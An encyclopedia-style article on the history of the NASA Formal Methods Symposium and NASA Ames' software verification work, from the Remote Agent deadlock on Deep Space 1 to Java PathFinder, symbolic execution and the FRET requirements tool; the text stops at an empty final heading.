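# The NASA Formal Methods Symposium and the role of NASA Ames in software verification

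## What formal methods are, and NASA's work on them before 2009

The NASA Formal Methods Symposium (NFM) is a yearly research meeting on mathematical methods for showing that critical software and hardware behave as intended. It has run since 2009 and grew out of workshops at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. According to NASA's *NFM history*, the Robust Software Engineering group at NASA Ames in California organised the first symposium and those in 2013, 2017, 2020 and 2024. In 1997 the same group, under an earlier name, found an error in spacecraft software. Two years later, a nearly identical error stopped an experiment in flight.

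### Testing, proof and the main techniques

Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for specifying a system and for checking or proving that it meets the specification. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, for instance that a process which locks a resource always releases it later. *NASA Langley's Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods* (Butler, Carreño and colleagues, 2002) compares the role of these methods to that of computational fluid dynamics in aircraft design. Engineers calculate how a wing will behave before anyone builds it, and the Langley researchers wanted software engineers to be able to do the same for software.

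Engineers usually gain confidence in software by testing it. They connect the program to a test harness, feed it a sequence of inputs and compare the outputs with the ones they expect. Pecheur explains in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that this works tolerably for a conventional controller, where human operators send the commands, but badly for an autonomous one, which has to respond to combinations of events that nobody chose. The number of combinations multiplies with the size of the system. Testing is even less reliable for concurrent programs, in which several parts run at once, because the processor switches between the parts at moments the programmer does not control. The same inputs can then lead to a different order of execution, so a program that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

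Testing aircraft software to the required reliability would also take too long. Butler and colleagues calculate that a team would have to run a system for more than a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to show that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a one-hour mission. Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs. That gives the required reliability only if the versions fail independently, and researchers had already rejected that assumption in experiments on less reliable software.

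A proof covers every possible run of a mathematical model of the system. Engineers still have to judge whether the model matches the real machine, and in practice they do more testing to check.

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation of a stated property. A state consists of all the model's values at one moment. The tool starts from the initial states, applies every possible move, and records the states it has visited, continuing until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of steps that led there, which makes the bug much easier to fix.

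The difficulty is state explosion, in which the number of states grows too fast to search. Thirty on/off switches have about a billion combinations, and a thirty-first switch doubles that. The number of possible execution orders grows similarly. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders. Some tools skip orders whose differences cannot affect the property being checked, and others handle whole sets of states at once as logical formulas. Even so, when Pecheur was writing, around the time of the Remote Agent flight in 1999, a model with several million states counted as very large. The main remedy was abstraction, which meant building a smaller model that left out most of the program. Someone had to judge which details were safe to leave out. According to Pecheur, this step and the translation into the tool's own language took more time than the checking, and both needed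 an expert.

Theorem proving means building a proof about a system and having a computer program check each step. Because such a proof can use induction, it can cover systems of unlimited size, which a model checker cannot search, but it requires skilled human labour. Johnson, Holloway and Butler (1992), in *Second NASA Formal Methods Workshop 1992*, put machine-checked proof at the top of three levels of rigour and describe the work there as arguing with "an ultimate skeptic who must be shown every detail". The lowest level is writing a formal specification, and the middle level is proving with pencil and paper that a detailed specification implies a more abstract one.

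Two other techniques, static analysis and runtime verification, are less demanding. Static analysis examines program code for possible errors without running it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft, made it a routine part of code review, according to Goodloe in *Formal Methods Applied to Safety-Critical Systems*. Outside NASA, *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports that Airbus used a static analyser to prove properties of significant portions of the A380's flight control and guidance unit. Runtime verification uses a separate program, called a monitor, to check a system against its specification while the system runs. The monitor checks only the current run, but it doesn't need to search all possible states. Goodloe presents runtime verification as a way to deal with systems too complex to test or verify exhaustively.

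### SIFT and the Langley programme

Langley came to formal methods through flight control. From 1972 it paid for research on fault-tolerant computers, because future aircraft might be too unstable for a pilot to take over when the computer failed. NASA's target was a failure probability of no more than one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. One of the resulting designs was SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), a machine with several identical processors. Three or more of them ran copies of each critical task, and the system took a majority vote on the results so that one faulty processor could not control the plane. Because software handled the voting and the recovery from faults, NASA gave SRI International, a research institute in California, a contract in the late 1970s to prove that SIFT's operating system was correct.

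Butler (2002), in *Formal Methods at NASA Langley*, says the project was "deemed a failure" because it missed its primary objective. NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) describes a July 1983 meeting in Atlanta, for which Langley chose about twenty researchers, including both advocates of formal verification and known sceptics. Many of them had read in SRI's publications that the proof extended from the abstract specification to the Pascal program. At the meeting they learned that the proof was unfinished, and that SRI had worked on a cleaned-up version of the program, not the one running on the delivered computer. The panel judged SRI's claims "strongly misleading". Panel members also pointed to three faulty axioms. A group of experts needed a day and a half to understand the top-level specification, which was supposed to be simple enough for a reader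 to check by eye.

The same review contains the best argument for continuing the work. While working on the proof, SRI had found four faults in SIFT's design that required changes to the implementation. Each would have made the machine tolerate a hardware fault badly in special circumstances. Even knowing what the faults were, the SRI team could not think of a test sequence that would have exposed them. This was SRI's opinion of its own work, but none of the panel's published comments disputes it. The project also produced lasting theory, including its best-known result, Byzantine agreement, a way for processors to settle on one value even when a faulty processor sends different values to different neighbours.

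Langley continued with the narrower aim of working on the critical parts of real systems and getting American aerospace companies to use the methods themselves. By 1992 it had a small in-house team and three five-year contracts, worth up to about $2.5 million each, with SRI and two other specialist firms. To reach industry, Butler and colleagues wrote, Langley would find a company engineer who believed in the idea, pay the research team to apply it to one of the company's designs, and then encourage the company to start its own programme. They admitted that practising engineers often struggled with tools that experts could handle, which took a long time to learn and had few of the conveniences of a commercial product.

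The approach sometimes worked. In one project Goodloe describes, SRI and Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, proved properties of the microcode for one instruction from each class on a new processor, the AAMP5. They found two errors while writing the specification, and the proofs caught two more that had been planted as a check. In autumn 1996, Rockwell Collins hired a full-time formal methods specialist.

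Langley's workshops served the same purpose. The first, in August 1990, was by invitation only. *NASA Formal Methods Workshop 1990* (Butler, 1990) lists among its goals giving the research teams a broader view of aerospace problems, and the workshop began with people from industry explaining flight control to logicians. The second, in August 1992, offered aerospace engineers tutorials on formal methods and included demonstrations of the tools. Further workshops followed in 1995, 1997 and 2000. By the sixth, in 2008, Langley was also working on air traffic, which Butler and Muñoz discussed in their talk, *NASA Langley's Formal Methods Research in Support of the Next Generation Air Transportation System*. A year later the workshop became the symposium, with Ames as the host.

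### The Remote Agent and the 1997 study

Ames, by contrast, had come to formal methods because its researchers were building artificial intelligence for spacecraft and their colleagues wanted to know how anyone could trust it.

Ames and JPL wrote the Remote Agent, a program to fly a spacecraft from goals instead of detailed commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks, and an Executive carried out the schedule by commanding the spacecraft. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft and suggested repairs. The planner and the diagnosis program worked from models that engineers had written by hand, while the Executive was a Lisp program that ran many tasks at once. In May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA had launched the previous October to test new technology, becoming the first AI software to control an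 operational spacecraft.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the Ames verification group, then named the Automated Software Engineering group, checked part of the Executive with SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. The group did this in April and May 1997, while the software was still in development.

They chose the Executive's core services, which let many tasks run at once without interfering with each other. A task often needs some property of the spacecraft to hold while it runs. For example, one task may need the camera on while another needs it off. To prevent such conflicts, each task must lock the property it needs in a lock table. A database records which properties currently hold. If a failure means a locked property no longer holds, a background process (a "daemon") should detect the mismatch between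 the table and the database and deal with the tasks that depend on that property.

This part of the Executive was about 3,000 lines of Lisp. The group reduced it by hand to a 500-line model in SPIN's language, keeping the operations on the lock table and dropping most of the rest. They also limited the number of tasks and properties so that the search would finish. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks. The checking took about one week, most of it also human time, because individual searches typically finished in 20 seconds or less, covering between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

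The group checked two properties. One was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The other was that if a locked property breaks, every task relying on it gets terminated. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, the second reads

□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed)

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

Searches with SPIN revealed five errors. Three violated the rule about broken properties, and a fourth violated the rule about locks. If the daemon interrupted a task just as it was about to release a lock, the task ended with the lock still in place. The fifth was an inefficiency in which a piece of code ran twice. The Executive's developers acknowledged the errors and said that testing would probably not have found them.

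One of the three matters most for what came later. The daemon sleeps until a change in the table or the database wakes it. Its authors had already seen that a change might arrive while the daemon was awake and busy, so they gave each kind of event a counter that goes up whenever the event occurs. Before going back to sleep, the daemon compares the counters with the total it saved earlier, and it sleeps only if nothing has changed. That closes nearly the whole gap. SPIN found the part still open:

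1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds them consistent.
2. It compares the counters with its saved total. They match, so its next instruction will be to sleep.
3. Before that instruction runs, the processor switches to another process. A property breaks, the database changes, and the event counter goes up by one.
4. The event's signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet asleep, so there is nothing for the signal to wake.
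5. The processor switches back. The daemon has already done its comparison, and it goes to sleep.

The broken property then goes unnoticed unless a later event wakes the daemon. The group suggested putting the comparison and the sleep instruction inside a critical section, which is code that the scheduler cannot interrupt.

In a test, this error appears only if the switch happens in the tiny interval between two particular instructions. A model checker controls the scheduling in its model and tries every order, so it finds unlikely orders as easily as common ones.

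Every error the group found in the model was also in the Lisp program. Finding no errors would have meant less, because the abstraction was informal and nobody had proved that it preserved the program's errors. Some may have been in the 2,500 lines the group left out. The work was a feasibility study of the technique and did not count towards clearing the software for flight. The formal qualification of the Remote Agent relied on conventional testing.

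### The deadlock in flight

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) give the flight team's own account of that testing in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test machines, so they ran most of their scenarios on cheaper simulators, where they found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. The software also went through more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. Havelund and colleagues give a much lower bug count, 100 to 200 in 18 months, but the two counts may cover different things.

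At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on May 17, 1999, telemetry confirmed that the Remote Agent was in control. By about 7 a.m. the next day, it was clear that something was wrong, because the ion engine was still thrusting when the software should have shut it down. The spacecraft and most of the Remote Agent were healthy, but the Executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team collected what information they could and ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives complete.

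They had found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon. Two threads, or concurrent strands, of the Executive were taking turns, each waiting for an event from the other before it continued. One thread checked an event counter, found no change and went to sleep. No critical section enclosed these two steps, and in flight the event arrived between them. The thread missed it and so never sent the event that the other thread was waiting for, which left both stuck in a deadlock. The fault had the same form as the one in the daemon, but the result was worse because no later event would wake the thread.

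JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes Nicola Muscettola of the Ames team, who said they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. The engineers quickly wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project declined to send it up because it had been tested too little and a second deadlock seemed very unlikely in a short run. On Friday the unpatched software ran for six more hours and completed the remaining objectives.

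That same Friday morning, the flight team gave the Ames verification group the Executive's source code without saying where the fault was, and challenged the group to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group set itself a Monday deadline because the flight team would be back from JPL then and might accidentally reveal something about the fault. The two teams had had no contact that week beyond a few emails, and the verification group knew only that the failure involved a "handshaking" exchange between a planner process and an Executive process.

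The group split into a front-end team and a back-end team. The front-end team read the code and by Saturday afternoon had picked out roughly 700 suspicious lines. They explained the structure of those lines to the back-end team without saying what they suspected. The back-end team spent most of its time understanding the code, then wrote a small abstract version in Java. Java PathFinder, a translator the group had begun building because the 1997 work was so laborious, translated this version into SPIN's language. On Sunday morning the search found a deadlock, which turned out to be the same one that had occurred in flight.

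Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that much of this was human work. People on both teams recognised the pattern from the 1997 daemon, which greatly narrowed the search. Once they had a suspected cause, building the model took about two hours. The model checker then showed that the suspicion was right and gave the exact sequence of steps. To keep the number of states small, the model used an informal shortcut. Its event counter ran only from 0 to 2 and then started again, so three events in a row would look like none. The group later built a tool that replaced the counter with true-or-false facts, such as whether two counts are equal, and used an automatic logic checker to make sure the replacement was sound.

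The weekend exercise is decent evidence that the technique could have caught the bug before flight if someone had applied it to the right code. The 1997 study covered only part of the Executive, and programmers wrote the faulty lines after it ended. The verification group's purpose was to evaluate the technology, and it had neither the assignment nor the staff to check everything. As a result, an error that the group had found, explained and shown how to fix in one part of the program recurred in another, and stopped the spacecraft's controller within a day of its taking over. The model checker's results didn't cover code written later, and in 1997 each new piece of code required more weeks of translation by hand. The Ames group concluded that it had to automate the translation and check the source code directly.

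## Java PathFinder and the first symposia, 1999 to 2016

### From translator to virtual machine

The Ames group wrote the first Java PathFinder to replace the hand translation that had slowed its work on the Remote Agent. As Havelund and Pressburger explained in *Model Checking Java Programs Using Java PathFinder* (1999), the tool translated a Java program into Promela, SPIN's modelling language. SPIN then searched the result for deadlocks and violated assertions, which are conditions a programmer writes into the code and expects to hold. The project was small, with about 5,000 lines of code and six users at a single site, according to an early web page, *Java PathFinder*.

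*Model Checking Programs*, by Visser, Havelund and colleagues, describes two weaknesses in the translator. Promela lacks some features that Java programs use, such as floating-point numbers. A translator also needs source code, which programmers often don't have for the libraries their programs call. In 2000 the group replaced the translator with its own model checker, built around a new Java virtual machine.

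A Java compiler turns source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that a virtual machine carries out. An ordinary virtual machine only runs a program forward, but the Ames machine could also store the program's complete state, continue running, then return to the stored state and try a different execution path.

*JavaPathfinder Tutorial* (Mehlitz, 2010) gives the example of a program that picks *a* at random from 0 and 1, picks *b* from 0, 1 and 2, and computes *a* / (*a* + *b* − 2). A test run makes each choice only once, so if it picks *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, it returns −1 and misses the error. Java PathFinder saves the program's state at each choice so that it can go back and try the other options. It starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, which gives 0, then returns to the second choice and tries *b* = 1, which also gives 0. When it tries *b* = 2, the program divides by zero, and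 the tool prints the choices that led to the error. It explores the choice of which thread runs next in the same way, which is how it finds errors like the Remote Agent's.

States were difficult to store because a Java program's state includes every object, every lock and, for each thread, a stack of unfinished method calls. The group's first attempt stored each state whole and quickly filled 512 megabytes of memory. A single step usually changes only a small part of the state, so the group instead stored each distinct part once, in a table, and recorded a state as a list of positions in the tables. The tool could then compare two states by comparing their lists, and rebuild an old state by looking up its parts. After these changes, the same memory held millions of states, and the tool could check between 6,000 and 10,000 of them per second. SPIN was still at least ten times faster, but the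 group accepted this in exchange for a tool that other people could understand and extend.

A common objection was that verification belongs at the design stage, because designs are simpler than programs and errors cost less to fix before the code is written. Visser and colleagues agreed for complicated algorithms, but pointed out that programmers introduce many deadlocks in details too fine for any design to cover. In the Remote Agent, for example, someone had forgotten to put a few lines in a critical section. *Java Model Checking*, a set of slides by Visser, Havelund and colleagues, added the practical point that programmers would use a model checker only if it accepted real programs.

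The group's best evidence from outside NASA came from Honeywell, an avionics maker. Aircraft makers were starting to run many programs on one computer, and Honeywell's operating system, DEOS, had to guarantee each program its share of processor time. Honeywell knew of an error in this guarantee that its tests had missed, and in 1998 it asked the Ames group to look for it without saying what it was. According to Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, the group modelled the scheduler in Java, ran the model through the translator, and found a subtle mistake in the way DEOS managed its threads' time budgets. Honeywell then set up its own model checking team. Lowry also reports that one person in the group could analyse about 30 lines of source code a day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002.

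The later tool could handle much larger programs, but this took time and memory. Mehlitz describes a search of a large web application with 18 threads that took almost four hours and used nearly 10 gigabytes of memory. The search found three pairs of missed signals, the kind of error that stopped the Remote Agent. Mehlitz estimated that analysing the trace by hand would have taken months.

### Symbolic execution

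A model checker works well when a program chooses among a few options, but badly when the program reads a number that could have billions of values. To handle such programs, the Ames group turned to symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of fixed values to find the inputs that lead down each path.

For example, a program might take two whole numbers, x and y, and check whether x > y. If so, it checks whether x + y > 10, and if that is also true, it raises an alarm. The tool starts with x and y as unknowns. At each check, it follows both branches and adds each branch's condition to a list for that path, called the path condition. It then gives each path condition to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas.

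| Path condition | Example input (x, y) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ y | (0, 0) | no alarm |
| x > y and x + y ≤ 10 | (1, 0) | no alarm |
| x > y and x + y > 10 | (6, 5) | alarm |

These three tests cover every path, however many values x and y can take.

The method can also find errors directly. In *Combining Unit-level Symbolic Execution and System-level Concrete Execution for Testing NASA Software*, Păsăreanu, Mehlitz and colleagues (2008) use a program that subtracts the smaller of two numbers from the larger and then asserts that the result is greater than zero. One path requires x > y and x − y ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both conditions, so the tool drops the path. Another requires x ≤ y and y − x ≤ 0, so the assertion fails when the numbers are equal. Loops are harder to check because each extra iteration creates a new path. The user has to limit the search depth, and the tool does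 not check runs beyond that limit.

Symbolic PathFinder, the Ames version, changed the bytecode instructions so that adding two numbers stores the expression "x + y" instead of their sum. Each value carries its symbolic expression as an optional label, so a program can run normally and then switch to symbols at a point that looks suspicious.

Ames and NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston tried the tool on prototype software for the Crew Exploration Vehicle, the capsule also known as Orion. The software, called the Onboard Abort Executive, monitors the ascent, checks whether the vehicle has broken any flight rules and picks the safest way to abort. The code had only about 600 lines but took about 65 inputs.

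Writing tests by hand took more than 20 hours and still missed some combinations of rules and aborts. Random testing triggered a few flight rules and no aborts. Symbolic PathFinder generated about 200 tests in under a minute, and they covered every rule and every abort. It also found a case in which the vehicle broke a flight rule and the software did not select an abort. The engineers at Johnson reran the tests on the next version, where one exposed a design error whose correction affected several other modules.

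Some of the first tests were physically impossible, such as one with the vehicle travelling at 24,000 feet per second at an altitude of zero. The team got realistic ranges from experts and simulations, then widened the simulated ranges slightly to avoid ruling out a real failure. A larger limitation was that the tool analysed a Java model of the prototype, and Păsăreanu's team thanks a colleague for help translating the code. The group had built its virtual machine to avoid translation, but someone still had to translate software that wasn't written in Java.

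In *Symbolic PathFinder*, Păsăreanu and Rungta (2010) report that the tool found two deadlocks and a race in one of Java's standard library classes, each in less than eight seconds. A race is an error in which the result depends on which thread gets to shared data first. They also admit that the tool scaled poorly because it explored paths exhaustively and had to solve constraints along the way.

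### Open source and outside users

NASA released Java PathFinder as open-source software in April 2005. Google Summer of Code's *The Java Pathfinder Team* (2011) describes it as one of the first ongoing NASA development projects released this way.

Fujitsu's American laboratory wanted to test web applications with Symbolic PathFinder, but the tool accepted numbers, true-or-false values and data structures as inputs, not the text that people type into web pages. According to NASA Spinoff's *Verification Tools Secure Online Shopping, Banking* (2010), Fujitsu wrote an extension that treats text as symbolic input and released it as open source, so the Ames team could use it too. Păsăreanu and Rungta report that Fujitsu used the tool on web applications of more than 60,000 lines. Indradeep Ghosh, a Fujitsu researcher, said that an industrial laboratory probably wouldn't have had the time or resources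 to develop the original technology.

Outside researchers presented work on Java PathFinder at the first symposium in 2009. Matt Staats presented a plan for generating tests that meet complex coverage requirements. Karthick Jayaraman and three co-authors presented jFuzz, a tool that runs a Java program on an actual input, records the conditions along the path, and changes them to find an input that takes a different path.

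### NFM 2009 and the Ames researchers

The first symposium met at Ames in April 2009. Its chairs, Ewen Denney, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu, also edited the *Proceedings of the First NASA Formal Methods Symposium* (2009). All three worked at Ames through other employers, Denney through the contractor SGT and the other two through Carnegie Mellon University. The organising committee came from Ames, Langley, JPL and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Ten of the 23 members of the programme committee, which chose the papers, worked at NASA or JPL. The others came from universities, research institutes and companies including Microsoft, Google and Rockwell Collins.

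The committee lists also show where people from the Ames group were now working. Klaus Havelund, who co-wrote the first Java PathFinder and worked on the Remote Agent, was at JPL. He stayed involved with the series and sent out NASA's call for papers for the 2026 symposium. John Penix, who also worked on the Remote Agent study, was at Google. Michael Lowry was still at Ames, as were Guillaume Brat, who co-wrote the second Java PathFinder, and Kristin Yvonne Rozier, who served on both committees. By 2017 Rozier was at Iowa State University, and she argued in *Specification* (2017) that writing specifications was the biggest bottleneck in formal methods.

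Mehlitz lists an award for the Ames work from IBM's Haifa Verification Conference in 2007 and a technology development award from the Federal Laboratory Consortium in 2009. The Association for Computing Machinery named Păsăreanu a fellow in its 2023 class for contributions to symbolic execution and to compositional verification, which checks a system one component at a time.

Denney and colleagues received 47 submissions and accepted 22. Few of the papers were about spacecraft. One group modelled a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves pain medication, and found that even this simple device produced a model too large for the model checker to verify in a reasonable time. Other papers covered railway signalling and fault diagnosis for Autosub 6000, an underwater vehicle.

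Edmund Clarke, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for inventing model checking, spoke about his 27 years of work on state explosion. Leslie Lamport of Microsoft discussed TLA+, his specification language, including what he considered its flaws. John O'Leary of Intel described a system combining model checking with theorem proving. Intel had used it in production for a decade, on chips including the Pentium 4 and the Core i7. Mats Heimdahl of the University of Minnesota chaired a panel titled "Formal Methods meet NASA needs".

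### How the series runs

A research group with members at six NASA centres runs the symposium, and a different centre usually hosts it each year.

| Host | Editions |
|---|---|
| Ames | 2009, 2013, 2017, 2020, 2024 |
| Langley | 2010, 2012, 2018, 2021, 2025 |
| JPL | 2011, 2015, 2022, 2026 |
| Johnson | 2014, 2019, 2023 |
| University of Minnesota | 2016 |

Langley organised the 2010 edition with Goddard and NASA Headquarters, and JPL organised the 2026 edition with the University of Southern California. NASA's list gives the Langley group as the organiser of the 2025 edition, while the NASA Formal Methods Symposium's *History* gives the College of William & Mary in Williamsburg, where the meeting took place. The 2020 and 2021 editions were online.

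Attendance is usually free, according to the NFM 2026 *Call for Papers*. NASA published the first two volumes of proceedings itself, and Springer has published them since 2011. Some symposia also led to special journal issues. *Selected Extended Papers of NFM 2017* (Barrett and Kahsai, 2018) contains longer versions of five of the 31 papers from the 2017 meeting at Ames.

Submissions rose and then fell. The 2009 committee accepted 47% of its 47 submissions. In 2018, Dutle, Muñoz and Narkawicz, the editors of that year's *NASA Formal Methods*, accepted 31 of 92, or 34%. The 2026 committee accepted 25 of 60, or 42%, according to the publisher's description of *NASA Formal Methods* (2026). The number of accepted papers changed much less than the number of submissions, so the 2018 rate was lower mostly because more papers were submitted.

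### Getting research into missions

People at the symposium often complained that NASA missions didn't use the research. Lowry had explained the difficulty in 2002. A space mission is already risky, so its manager is reluctant to add a technology that has never flown. But the technology can't fly until a manager accepts it. NASA created its New Millennium programme, which included Deep Space 1, partly to solve this problem. Even then, Lowry wrote, managers would need convincing that engineers could verify the new software for their own mission.

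Lowry argued that missions would soon need better tools anyway, because their software was growing so fast. Voyager, launched in 1977, had about 3,000 lines of flight software. Mars Pathfinder had 160,000 and the International Space Station 1.7 million. To estimate what this meant for reliability, Lowry adapted a model of software costs:

expected critical errors = k × (S / 100)^1.2

Here S is the number of lines of code, 100 is the assumed size of one module, and k is a constant. The exponent is greater than 1 because the parts of a larger program have more ways to interfere with each other. Lowry set k so that a program of 100,000 lines would have 0.4 critical errors on average, based on recent missions. A program ten times as long would have about 16 times as many, or 6.3. Better analysis tools would lower k, and better management would lower the exponent to about 1.1. Lowry acknowledged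 that nobody had validated the model. It illustrates his argument more than supports it, since he took the exponent from data on costs and schedules and assumed that errors grow in the same way.

At NFM 2009, Bill Othon of Johnson Space Center said that managers control risk by using mature processes they understand well, and that they have even less room for error with a crew on board. He expected future missions to the Moon and Mars to force a change, because spacecraft and crews would have to rely less on support from Earth. But researchers would first have to field-test their methods and demonstrate their value to designers. Othon also reviewed NASA's efforts to evaluate formal methods for the design of Orion.

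The work on the Onboard Abort Executive is a good answer to Othon, though it involved only a prototype. The Ames group gave the engineers at Johnson tests, which they already knew how to use, so they didn't have to learn a logic or trust a proof. The tests found an important design error. Visser and colleagues had hoped for something more general. They thought that if researchers worked on ordinary programming languages, a "technology demand" might replace the problem of technology transfer.

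By 2010 there was some demand for Java PathFinder, but not much of it came from missions. Mehlitz wrote that most of its users were academics, with collaborations at more than 20 universities. Several large companies also used it, though few apart from Fujitsu talked about it. It had many uses within NASA, but mostly at Ames and mostly for checking models. NASA Spinoff, which exists to publicise NASA technology, gives a more favourable picture. It lists flight control, robot commands and air traffic management among the software that had benefited, but doesn't say how much of that software ever flew. Mehlitz also described practical obstacles. The tool ran about ten times slower than an ordinary virtual machine, its configuration could be intimidating, and users often had to write missing pieces of Java's libraries themselves. Only a small team at Ames maintained it.

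The question came up again at NFM 2016 in Minneapolis. Michael Aguilar, a NASA Technical Fellow, gave a keynote listed on the NASA Formal Methods Symposium's *NFM 2016* (2016) page as "Where Formal Methods Might Find Application on Future NASA Missions". That afternoon, according to the *Schedule*, Lowry chaired 90 minutes of breakout discussions on "connecting the dots" between formal methods and future missions, and the groups reported back the next morning. For the *Breakout Session*, Lowry supplied a presentation matching formal methods to the capabilities NASA needed, along with NASA documents on seven technology areas.

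## Requirements and monitors for autonomous systems, 2012 to 2026

### Autonomy in the calls for papers

At the first symposium, Othon expected future spacecraft to rely less on Earth, and later calls for papers included autonomous systems. NASA's call for the fourth symposium, in 2012, listed autonomous robots and the automatic docking of spacecraft among the systems that needed assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety. By 2018 NASA had added software for drones and for managing drone traffic. In 2023 it added caretaker robots and deep-space habitats that have to run with nobody aboard.

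For NFM 2024, which Ames hosted, NASA cited its Moon to Mars plans and gave the safety of autonomous systems its own heading in the list of topics. According to NASA's *NFM 2024*, the programme opened with a talk by Butler Hine of Ames on the autonomy challenges of future missions and included a panel on trusted autonomy and a session on robotics. The 2026 *Schedule* lists a whole session on runtime monitoring for autonomous systems.

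The emphasis on autonomous systems has grown, but the subject is not new, since the Ames group was checking the Remote Agent's software twelve years before the first symposium. The calls for papers also partly reflect the interests of the host centres that wrote them. Langley, which works on air traffic, hosted in 2012 and listed air traffic alongside robots, while habitats appeared in a year when Johnson, the centre for human spaceflight, hosted.

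### Why autonomy is hard to verify

In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) argues that autonomous systems are hard to verify because they make their own decisions and do so in the real world. Their sensors are noisy, and they often navigate with prebuilt maps that go out of date when the surroundings change. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between the designers' model of the environment and the environment itself. Physical tests avoid this gap, but they take a long time to set up, and an unfinished robot can hurt the people testing it.

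A planner that works from written rules is fairly easy to inspect, but it is much harder to explain why a learned component, such as a neural network trained on data, chose one action over another. Luckcuck recommends using learned components only for tasks that rules handle badly, such as recognising objects, and designing the rest of the system so that their mistakes don't spread.

Another, more ordinary problem is that engineers write requirements in English. *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, a tutorial by Mavridou from Ames, includes an example from a set of Lockheed Martin challenge problems, in which the autopilot has to lock in a pull-up, or climb, if the aircraft goes beyond a sensor limit while the pilot isn't in control. It is unclear whether this applies the whole time the conditions hold or only at the moment they become true. A human pilot or operator can fill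 such gaps with common sense, but a program will do whatever its programmer guessed the requirement meant.

### FRET

The Ames group develops the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) as open-source software. Engineers write each requirement in FRETISH, a restricted form of English with five fields, and FRET translates the requirements into logical formulas. NASA's slides describe the contents of each field, and a requirement for an imaginary rover shows how the fields fit together.

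| Field | What it contains | Rover example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The period in which the requirement applies | in survey mode |
| Condition | A true-or-false expression that further limits when the response must happen | when battery < 20 |
| Component | The part of the system that must respond | the rover shall |
| Timing | When the response must happen, relative to the scope and condition | within 5 seconds |
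| Response | What must then be true | satisfy returning |

Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025). If the engineer leaves out the scope, the rover's requirement applies throughout the mission.

FRET translates the sentence into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) of ordinary temporal logic. Let *low* mean that the battery is below 20%, and *returning* that the rover is on its way back. The English sentence "when battery is below 20 percent, the rover shall within 5 seconds start its return" has at least two readings. In the crossing reading, the rule applies at the moment the battery drops below 20%:

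□((low ∧ ¬Y low) → ◇[0,5] returning)

Here Y means "one second earlier", so the part in brackets is true only when *low* has just become true. In the level reading, the rule applies at every moment the battery is below 20%:

□(low → ◇[0,5] returning)

The two formulas look almost the same, but they disagree about this run:

| Second | Battery | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | surveying |
| 1 | 19% | surveying |
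| 4 | 19% | turns back |
| 60 | 15% | gives up the return and goes back to surveying |
| 65 | 15% | still surveying |

Under the crossing reading, the run satisfies the requirement because the battery crossed the threshold once, at second 1, and the rover was returning by second 4. Under the level reading, the run violates the requirement because the battery is low at second 60 and the rover doesn't return within the next five seconds. The level reading is better for getting the rover back, since a programmer who had the crossing reading in mind could meet the requirement exactly and still lose the vehicle. The crossing reading is better for other requirements, such as one where the response is "send a warning to Earth", because under the level reading the rover would keep sending warnings until its battery recharged.

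Few engineers would notice this difference by looking at the formulas. FRET therefore also explains each requirement in words and diagrams and includes a simulator, as *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes, so an engineer can see how a requirement behaves over time before anyone builds on it.

FRET also checks whether a set of requirements is realizable, meaning that some program could meet all of them whatever inputs it receives. Finding a conflict in the requirements costs much less than finding it in the rover. Suppose a second requirement is that the rover stay where it is while its drill is in the ground. The two requirements don't contradict each other outright, because both hold in any run where the battery stays charged during drilling. But the set isn't realizable, because the rover can't obey both if the battery falls below 20% just as a ten-second drilling operation begins.

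All of this depends on FRET translating correctly, because an error would make every later tool check the wrong formula. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), a team from Langley, Ames and the National Institute of Aerospace, built a proof framework for FRETISH to give the language a more rigorous basis.

FRET can translate requirements into contracts for the Kind 2 model checker and into runtime monitors. However, *Adventures in FRET and Specification* notes that it cannot automatically translate them for proof-based methods such as Event-B, although earlier work had found proof useful for requirements that model checking handles badly. Anyone who wants such a proof has to rewrite the requirement by hand, which is the kind of work the Ames group had been trying to eliminate since 1997.

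*Robotics: A New Mission for FRET Requirements*, which was presented at NFM 2024, applied FRET to robots after engineers had already tried the tool on aircraft controls. NASA's programme credits the paper to Gricel Vázquez and Radu Calinescu of York, Marie Farrell of Manchester, and Anastasia Mavridou and Thomas Pressburger of Ames. Later that afternoon, Mavridou, another Ames researcher and two researchers from the physics laboratory CERN presented work connecting FRET to a checker for the small computers that run industrial machinery.

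### From a requirement to a monitor

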